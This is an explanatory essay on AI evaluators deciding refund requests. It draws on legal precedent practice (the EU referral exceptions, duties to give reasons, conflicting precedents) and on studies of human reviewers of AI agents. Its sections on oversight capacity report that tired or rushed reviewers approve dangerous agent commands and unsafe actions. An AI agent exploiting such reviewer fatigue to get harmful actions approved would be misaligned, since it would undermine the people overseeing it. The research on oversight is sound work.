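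Caputo suggests two remedies. Developers could rank the principles, so that higher ones guide the use of lower ones and settle conflicts between them. They could also attach decided cases to the principles. A language model would write cases that test a principle such as fairness, and members of the public would decide them. If people who had chosen different principles reached the same result, developers could build on that incompletely theorised agreement. Caputo prefers this to the *Case Repositories* approach, in which experts choose the facts to vary, because experts may overlook what matters to other people.

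Caputo has not tested this plan, and it has problems. Caputo acknowledges in the 2024 paper that a model tends to write cases near the usual meaning of a word, so it may miss the unusual ones where gaps are most likely. The paper also leaves open which decisions would count as precedents and how much weight each would carry. Caputo also notes that American federal courts refuse to give opinions on questions that don't arise from a real dispute, to avoid making rules without grounds. People who decide hundreds of invented cases would be answering such questions.

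The comparison also has limits. Caputo points out that pretraining applies no moral test to the text, whereas Dworkin's judge rejects readings that lack a principle. A more basic difference is that a precedent binds because a court had the power to decide the case, while a web page in the training data has no such authority, however many others resemble it. A judge also hears both sides and gives reasons, and the losing party can often appeal. Even a model that extended past patterns as well as a judge does would still do only part of a judge's job.

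### When a court must ask a higher court

Courts sometimes refer a question to another court instead of answering it. In the European Union, any national court may ask the Court of Justice what a provision of EU law means, and a court whose decisions nobody can appeal must generally do so. The Court of Justice answers the question, and the national court then decides the dispute. The answer binds that court and other national courts that face a similar question.

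The exceptions come from the Court of Justice's *C.I.L.F.I.T. v Ministry of Health* (1982). Italian textile firms said they had paid an inspection charge of 700 lire per quintal of imported wool when they owed only 70, and they later argued that an EU regulation barred the charge. The Ministry of Health replied that the regulation so obviously didn't cover wool that there was no need to ask the Court of Justice. Italy's highest civil court then asked the Court of Justice whether it had to refer a question even if it had no reasonable doubt about the answer.

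The Court of Justice held that a court of last instance must refer a question of EU law unless one of three conditions holds:

- The question is irrelevant, because no possible answer to it could affect the outcome.
- The Court of Justice has already interpreted the provision. The earlier question need not have been strictly identical.
- The correct application of the law is "so obvious as to leave no scope for any reasonable doubt".

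The third exception applies only if the national court is convinced that the answer would be equally obvious to the courts of other member states and to the Court of Justice. The court must also consider that EU law has several equally valid language versions and uses terms that may have a different meaning in national law. Even when an exception applies, the court may still refer the question.

In 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union kept all three exceptions in *Consorzio Italian Management*. According to its press release, *The Court clarifies its case-law in Cilfit* (2021), the answer must now seem equally obvious to the other courts of last instance, rather than to all the courts of other member states. The mere possibility of several readings doesn't create a reasonable doubt. But a court that learns of conflicting decisions on the point must be especially careful, and a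 court that decides not to refer must show in its reasons which exception applies.

Critics have attacked the third exception from opposite sides. Michal Bobek, who advised the Court of Justice of the European Union on the 2021 case as Advocate General, asked how a national court could find out what is obvious to courts elsewhere. Verfassungsblog (2021) reports complaints that the test is too strict, and that it is impractical because it involves 23 other language versions. Debrecen Sun's *The Court should revisit its case law* (2021) reports that Bobek also thought it unfeasible to refer every case with a reasonable doubt, because requests were rising quickly and the EU court's resources were limited.

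The opposite worry is that courts find their own answers obvious too readily. In 1982, the textile firms warned of a "serious risk" in letting national supreme courts judge which questions were reasonable. An outsider can't check that assessment if the court gives no reasons. From 2020 to 2023, the immigration chamber of the Dutch Council of State issued 11,047 judgments on the merits, 85% of them with only summary reasons. The Council said it had fully examined every appeal. That may be true, but readers of the summary reasons could not tell why it had decided not to refer a question.

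The Dutch figures come from *Remling* (2026), a Court of Justice of the European Union case about a Moroccan man who had applied for a Dutch residence permit. The court ruled that national law may allow summary judgments, but a court of last instance must still give specific and concrete reasons why an exception applies, even if neither party has asked for a reference. How much it must explain depends on the exception.

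### What an evaluator could borrow

The three exceptions correspond closely to checks that an evaluator might make:

| Exception | Refund request | Check for the evaluator | Reasons that *Remling* requires of a court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant question | A repeat customer has a bank statement, which may or may not be a receipt | Does every possible answer lead to the same verdict? | Usually brief |
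| Question already answered | The seller is at fault, and the customer is late but has a receipt | Does a precedent force the outcome? | A citation if the questions are materially identical, perhaps more if they are not |
| Obvious answer | The customer is on time and has a receipt, with nothing against | Would the managers find it equally obvious? | Fuller, including why other courts would agree |

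A program can make the first two checks from a list of factors. The first is close to the test the Dutch police system uses to decide whether a missing fact is worth investigating. A program can't make the third check this way, but an evaluator that never used it would send managers many requests they could approve at a glance.

An evaluator's confidence is poor evidence that an answer is obvious to others. Asking more models may not help much, since different models often make the same mistakes. It would be better to show managers some of the requests the evaluator considers obvious and see whether they agree.

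An AI evaluator could easily adopt the duty to give reasons. For each request it decides alone, it could record which exception it relied on and, if it relied on the second, which precedent it used. A program could then check the record for the first two exceptions. For the third, the evaluator could write an explanation, which would at least give a reviewer something to dispute, although it might not reflect how the model reached its verdict.

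The freedom to refer a question that looks settled is also worth copying. For example, an evaluator that notices a product recall should be able to ask a person about it even if a precedent requires a refusal.

In 1982 the Danish government argued that a court whose decisions can become precedents should avoid settling open questions of EU law itself wherever possible. The Court of Justice did not include this further safeguard in its ruling. The argument applies strongly to an evaluator that stores its own verdicts, because one doubtful approval could decide thousands of later requests. If the evaluator has to decide an open question because no manager is available, it could mark the verdict as provisional and keep it out of the case base.

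The EU procedure also separates the question from the dispute. A manager can rule on whether a bank statement counts as a receipt without deciding the whole refund request. The evaluator can ask that question, apply the answer, and leave the rest of the file unchanged.

### Better judgement and the right to decide

There are two reasons to pass a novel case to a person. The person may know better than the evaluator, or may have the authority to decide the case. Often the same person has both the knowledge and the authority, as an experienced manager who sets refund policy does, but not always. A law professor may understand a dispute better than the judge, yet the professor's opinion doesn't settle it.

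The first reason weakens as models improve. Suppose an error costs ten times as much as a review and managers are wrong 5% of the time. The cost rule then favours a review only when the evaluator's chance of error is above 15%. An evaluator that is wrong in 30% of novel cases should escalate them, but one that is wrong in 10% should not. If the evaluator is wrong in only 3%, the manager would make more mistakes than the evaluator, so escalating would be harmful even if reviews were free.

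The calculation assumes that a verdict can be right or wrong before anyone decides the case. That makes sense for a missing delivery date, and on Dworkin's view it may make sense for every case. But if the marketplace has no policy on sellers at fault and repeat customers, there is no standard for counting errors. Caputo notes that Hart compared a judge who applies a clear rule to the scorer in a game. A scorer has no power to change what counts as a goal, even if they never make a mistake.

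An evaluator could be trained to predict the manager's verdicts, with an error defined as a verdict the manager would reject. If it were right 99% of the time, its predictions would be very useful for drafting rulings, but the manager would still not have decided the cases. The manager might also have no settled view to predict, because people often work out what they want only when they face a real case. This was Hart's point about the limits of foresight.

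Baum and colleagues give a related argument for keeping a person responsible. They hold that the reasons an agent should follow depend partly on the role of the person it works for. A research supervisor, for example, has duties to students that a journalist writing to the same students does not. Even careful people in similar positions may set different rules for their agents, so a better model can't discover one correct set of rules for everyone. The person who sets the rules must also answer for what the agent does, even when not at fault, because that person had the chance to take precautions.

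Authority can be delegated, however. A marketplace could authorise its evaluator to fill any gap in its rubrics for requests below $50 without a manager's permission. More accurate models make such delegation more sensible, so fewer cases may need a person's authority in future. But however accurate the model is, someone with authority still has to decide to delegate it and accept responsibility for the results.

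The two reasons call for different kinds of help. If the evaluator lacks knowledge, an expert is enough, and a stronger model may be too. If the case needs a decision from someone with authority over policy, neither a stronger model nor an expert without that authority can replace a manager. When the evaluator escalates a case, it should therefore state which kind of help it needs, because otherwise a reviewer without authority may accidentally make policy.

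### A public court for AI

It is fairly clear who has authority at a refund desk, but much less clear who should decide what fairness means for an AI system that affects millions of people. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, argues that a private company can't give its own principles the legitimacy that such power requires. He describes two deficits: people can't see how a model reaches its decisions, and the model isn't part of the political community whose members it judges. Better explanations might reduce the first deficit, but greater accuracy wouldn't make the model part of that community.

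Abiri proposes that citizens help write an AI constitution. The public would propose ideas, a smaller group would draft the text, and the public would then approve it by a vote or in some other way. Developers would be required or given strong incentives to train their most capable models on the result.

In Abiri's proposal, an AI Court would interpret the constitution. Anyone who believed that an AI system had violated a principle could bring a case, and the court would publish its rulings as precedents. For example, it might find that a lending system discriminated by refusing qualified applicants from minority neighbourhoods more often than white applicants with similar finances. Developers would use the ruling to train later models. A model could cite the precedents for its decision, and the people affected could reply that their case was different or that the precedent was wrong. Abiri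 builds on Chen and Zhang's *Case Law Grounding*, but has a public institution choose the precedents.

Abiri calls the proposal a thought experiment, and the proposal assumes that training on written principles works. He also acknowledges that courts would struggle to review opaque models' decisions, and that developers can't keep retraining models already in use. Most rulings would therefore affect only later models. This delay is less of a problem for an evaluator that keeps its precedents in a separate case base, because its operator could add a ruling the day the court published it.

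A court that waits for lawsuits would also miss many gaps. A customer who is wrongly denied a $10 refund probably won't sue, and a customer who wrongly receives one has no reason to complain. The EU procedure offers a partial remedy, since it lets a national court refer a question even when neither party asks. If evaluators could do the same, the AI Court would learn of gaps no plaintiff had noticed, though only those an evaluator could recognise. The court would also need a way to choose among the questions, because a widely used evaluator could send more in a day than a court could answer in a year.

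## How much can reviewers take on, and how long should their rulings bind?

A refund manager faces the AI Court's problem on a smaller scale. Every escalated request takes time, and a manager who gets too many may start approving them without reading them.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this effect. A guard scores the risk of each action that an AI agent proposes. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a reviewer whose reliability r depends on ℓ, the number of reviews so far:

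r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. If it is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, 60% of them at the 45th review, and 20% from the 65th onwards. With too little escalation, dangerous actions go ahead without review. With too much, the reviewer is tired by the time they arrive. Turan varied the threshold on a set of 125 actions:

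| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions missed at that rate | Missed if every action is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan simulated the reviewers, assumed the shape of their fatigue curve and was the only person to label the actions. Turan says the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The percentages are also a poor guide for other settings because Turan chose mostly hard cases, and 83 of the 125 actions (66%) should have gone to a person. An evaluator whose cases are mostly routine would probably do best with a far lower escalation rate.

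Reviewing a harmless request takes time and may also make the reviewer less careful with the next one. The model does account for this second effect, which the cost rule leaves out. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, had earlier trained a system to consider the expert's workload when deciding whether to escalate. It did better than methods that assume constant human accuracy, but this test also used modelled fatigue.

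### What happens to real reviewers

Real reviewers seem to catch less as a session goes on, but some catch very little from the start. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The company was comparing people with its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had little to lose. Even so, 17% is far below the perfect detection that Turan's model assumes for a fresh reviewer, so sending people fewer requests would not be enough.

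Scrutiny may also decline over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. But the agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra trust. The study had no measure of code quality that could show whether they had.

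In medicine, repetition seems to matter more than the total amount of work. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied how 112 clinicians responded to automatic reminders about patients' care. With each additional reminder per visit, the likelihood of accepting one fell by 30%. It fell by another 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, and acceptance of six new reminders did not decline over time. Accepting a reminder isn't always right, so these figures measure how responsive clinicians were, not how accurate. The results are still encouraging for an evaluator that stores rulings, because it can avoid asking people the same question again.

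Rest and pace may also matter, but Turan's formula includes neither. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites research in which radiologists' errors peaked 10 to 12 hours into a shift. But *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* describes a hospital where reports needed no more corrections at night than during the day. Radiologists there handled about 20 reports an hour at night, compared with 26 during the day, and had at least 24 hours of rest before a night shift.

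Many reviewers work much faster than that. The University of Queensland (2025) reports interviews with content moderators in India who typically had 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, less than 20 seconds each. They commonly chose whichever decision took the least time. In security, *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a company's 2023 survey in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not act on 67% of them. Users of AI agents sometimes give up reviewing altogether. Of the 290 incident reports examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 involved automatic approval.

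Better information helps, but it takes time to read. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 people to approve or deny an agent's actions. Some of these actions were harmful only because of earlier steps, such as sending an approved recipient a file that contained forbidden data. Each participant used one of four interfaces:

| Information shown | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
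|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organising them may have helped further, but the adjusted difference between the last two interfaces was 7.9 percentage points, with an interval that included zero. People took about twice as long with the best interface as with the short description, so they could review only about half as many actions in the same time.

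An operator should therefore work out how many cases people can review properly before setting a threshold. If a manager has five hours a day for rulings and each takes ten minutes, the manager can make 30 a day. With 1,000 refund requests a day, the evaluator can escalate 3% of them. If more than 30 are undecided, it could group requests that raise the same question and start with the questions that would settle the most requests.

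### How one ruling can reduce later escalations

With only the late return and repeat customer cases on file, eight of the sixteen combinations of factors at the refund desk are undecided. Suppose these eight make up half of all requests, and the manager makes four rulings:

| Ruling | Undecided combinations it settles | Requests still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 50% |
| Approve: on time, with a receipt | 1 | 20% |
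| Refuse: late, with a receipt | 2 | 10% |
| Refuse: on time, without a receipt | 1 | 4% |
| Approve: seller at fault, late, earlier refund | 4 | 0% |

The percentages are invented, but the number of combinations each ruling settles follows from the result model. The first ruling settles only one combination but saves the most work, because requests like it are common. The last settles four because the manager approved the weakest request in which the seller was at fault. If the manager had refused it, the ruling would have settled only that combination, since the other three are stronger.

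Escalations stay level instead of falling if the system doesn't store rulings, or if decisions depend on facts that the factors leave out. They can rise again when someone adds a factor. Suppose the marketplace starts to count a recall as a reason for approval, and none of the past cases involved one. When a product has been recalled, the nine combinations the marketplace already approves are still approved, but the seven it refuses become undecided. A large recall could then send many requests to the manager at once.

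Even when every combination of factors is settled, the operator should keep randomly checking as many settled requests as before, because a factor may still be missing.

### When rulings conflict

Reviewers disagree with one another and change their minds, so their rulings can contradict each other, as many did at the Dutch driving office. When rulings conflict, the facts alone do not show which one to follow.

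Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, add the date of each decision and the rank of the court that made it. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Find the earlier decisions that apply to the new case.
2. Keep those from courts whose decisions bind the court that is now deciding.
3. Remove any that a court with the power to overrule them has since contradicted.
4. Remove the deciding court's own earlier decisions if they overlooked a binding precedent. Lawyers call such decisions *per incuriam*. A lower court must still follow a higher court's decision, even if it has this fault.
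5. Among the rest, follow the highest court, and if that court has contradicted itself, follow its latest decision.

An older ruling by the head of policy would therefore prevail over a newer one by a manager. Di Florio and colleagues prove that the procedure gives a single answer if at least one binding precedent remains and no two decisions count as simultaneous. They treat decisions made on the same day or in the same week as simultaneous if neither court could have known about the other's decision. Two managers who gave opposite rulings on the same afternoon would create this problem, and someone would have to choose between the rulings.

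In the later logic by Di Florio and colleagues, an overruled decision can regain its force. Suppose the head of policy approves a refund in January for a repeat customer whose seller was at fault. In March a team leader approves a similar request, and in June the manager, unaware of the January ruling, refuses another. The manager outranks the team leader, so the June refusal seems to overrule the March approval. But the manager had no authority to contradict the head of policy, so the refusal cannot overrule the March approval, which stands. The operator should therefore mark overruled decisions instead of deleting them, since they may come back into force.

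Following the latest ruling makes sense when the reviewer has changed their mind, but it is riskier when the reviewer has become less careful. If managers drift towards approval as the code reviewers did, recent approvals would gradually replace stricter rulings without anyone deciding to change the policy. Before storing a ruling that contradicts an earlier one, the software could show the manager both and ask whether the new one should overrule the old. It could also require a second manager to agree, much as the UK Supreme Court usually sits in a larger panel when it departs from its own decisions.

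### When the order of cases changes the outcome

In some systems, an outcome can depend on which cases arrived first, even if nobody has made a new judgement. Paulino-Passos and Toni (2021), in *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation*, prove this for a method that starts from a default outcome and treats past cases as exceptions. A past case applies if the new case has all its features. One applicable case defeats another with the opposite outcome if it has all of the other's features and at least one more.

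Their example concerns homicide and defamation, but refunds can have the same structure. Suppose another marketplace approves refunds by default and has four rulings:

- Late: refuse.
- Late, seller at fault: approve.
- Earlier refund: refuse.
- Earlier refund, recalled product: approve.

Anna's refund request is late, but the seller is at fault, which offsets the lateness. She has also had an earlier refund, and nothing offsets that, so the system refuses her request. Ben's request is the same except that his product has been recalled. The recall offsets his earlier refund, so the system approves his request.

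Now suppose the system stores Anna's refusal before it considers Ben's request. Her case has all the features of the "late, seller at fault" ruling plus an earlier refund, so it defeats that ruling. Lateness then counts against Ben again, and the system refuses him. Storing Anna's refusal changed Ben's outcome even though it contained no new judgement, since the system had worked it out from the four rulings.

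The property that prevents this is cautious monotonicity. If a case base D gives outcome a in one case and outcome b in another, then adding a to D must not change b. In symbols, where ⊢ means "gives the outcome":

if D ⊢ a and D ⊢ b, then D ∪ {a} ⊢ b

Paulino-Passos and Toni restore the property by having the system use only "surprising" cases, whose outcomes it would not have predicted from the other cases it uses. Anna's refusal is not surprising, so the system leaves it out and approves Ben's request whether or not it has already decided hers.

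Their algorithm adds cases in order of detail rather than arrival, because a case can become surprising later. Suppose the first ruling approves a late request in which the seller was at fault. It matches the default, so it seems unnecessary. But if the system discards it and later learns to refuse late requests, it will wrongly refuse those in which the seller was at fault. An operator should therefore keep every human ruling on file and choose again which ones to use whenever a new one arrives.

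In a test on 32 trade secrets cases, the original and corrected methods produced the same structure. But Paulino-Passos and Toni constructed two new cases in which a lawyer could manipulate the original method, changing the outcome of the second case by bringing the first one beforehand.

*Cautious Monotonicity in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2020) excluded identical cases with opposite outcomes, but the corrected method can also handle these. If no other rulings bear on the two cases, it keeps the one whose outcome differs from the default. This gives a definite answer, but it is a poor way to settle a disagreement between two managers. If approval is the default, the stricter manager would win only because refusal differs from it.

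Under the result model, storing an outcome that precedents already force adds nothing, so the original method's fault does not arise. But the order in which people rule on requests can still change later outcomes. In the first marketplace, there are four combinations in which the seller is at fault and the customer has had an earlier refund. All four become approvals if a lenient manager gets the weakest of these requests first and approves it, but all four become refusals if a strict manager gets the strongest first and refuses it. Before storing such a ruling, the marketplace could ask a second manager about another request that the ruling would settle.

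### How far and how firmly should a ruling bind?

A narrow ruling covers only cases at least as strong as the one decided, while a broad one extends to cases with new reasons against the outcome. A binding ruling decides later cases, while an advisory one is only a reason that the next decision-maker may reject. Each choice can go wrong in its own way:

| Choice | Cost if it is a mistake | How people would find out |
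|---|---|---|
| Broad | The evaluator decides cases the manager would have decided differently | Only through audits or complaints |
| Narrow | The manager keeps answering much the same question | The requests keep arriving |
| Binding | A bad ruling is repeated in every similar case | Only through audits or complaints |
| Advisory | Similar customers get different answers, and people keep reviewing settled questions | By comparing decisions |

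The cost rule can help in choosing between a broad ruling and a narrow one. If an error costs ten times as much as a review, a broad ruling is cheaper when the manager would disagree with it in fewer than 10% of the additional cases it covers. Nobody knows that percentage in advance, which is another reason to start with a narrow ruling and let the manager widen it after seeing some of those cases.

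Chen and Zhang's experiments give some support to binding rulings, although people judging one community's comments did better when they could depart from precedents. For most AI evaluators, a sensible arrangement would be for rulings to bind the evaluator and junior reviewers, but for someone with authority over the policy to be able to overturn them.

New rulings could also have a trial period in which a second person decides some of the cases a ruling covers without seeing it. A few agreements are only weak evidence that the ruling is sound. If reviewers would reject a ruling in 20% of cases, five checks would still show no disagreement 33% of the time. With 20 checks, that falls to about 1%.

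### When to reopen an old ruling

Giving every ruling an expiry date would be simple but expensive. A marketplace with 1,200 rulings that each last a year would have to review 100 a month, most of them probably still sound. It would be better to reopen a ruling when there is a specific reason to doubt it:

- Someone adds a factor that the original reviewer did not consider, such as a recall.
- The reason for the ruling no longer holds, for example because AI agents now file claims that few people would have bothered to make.
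- The reviewer did not know about an earlier ruling with higher authority.
- People who check a sample of its results disagree with them more often than the operator accepts.
- The reviewer made it in a few seconds, or at the end of a very long queue, and many later verdicts depend on it.

A manager who merely preferred the other outcome has a weaker case for overturning a ruling, because customers and sellers benefit from predictable decisions.

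To reopen rulings properly, the operator needs a record of which ruling decided each request. If the manager overrules a refusal, the marketplace can then find the customers who were denied refunds because of it and decide whether to pay them. It can also find any automatic verdicts that the evaluator based on the old ruling and stored as precedents, which would otherwise continue to influence new decisions.
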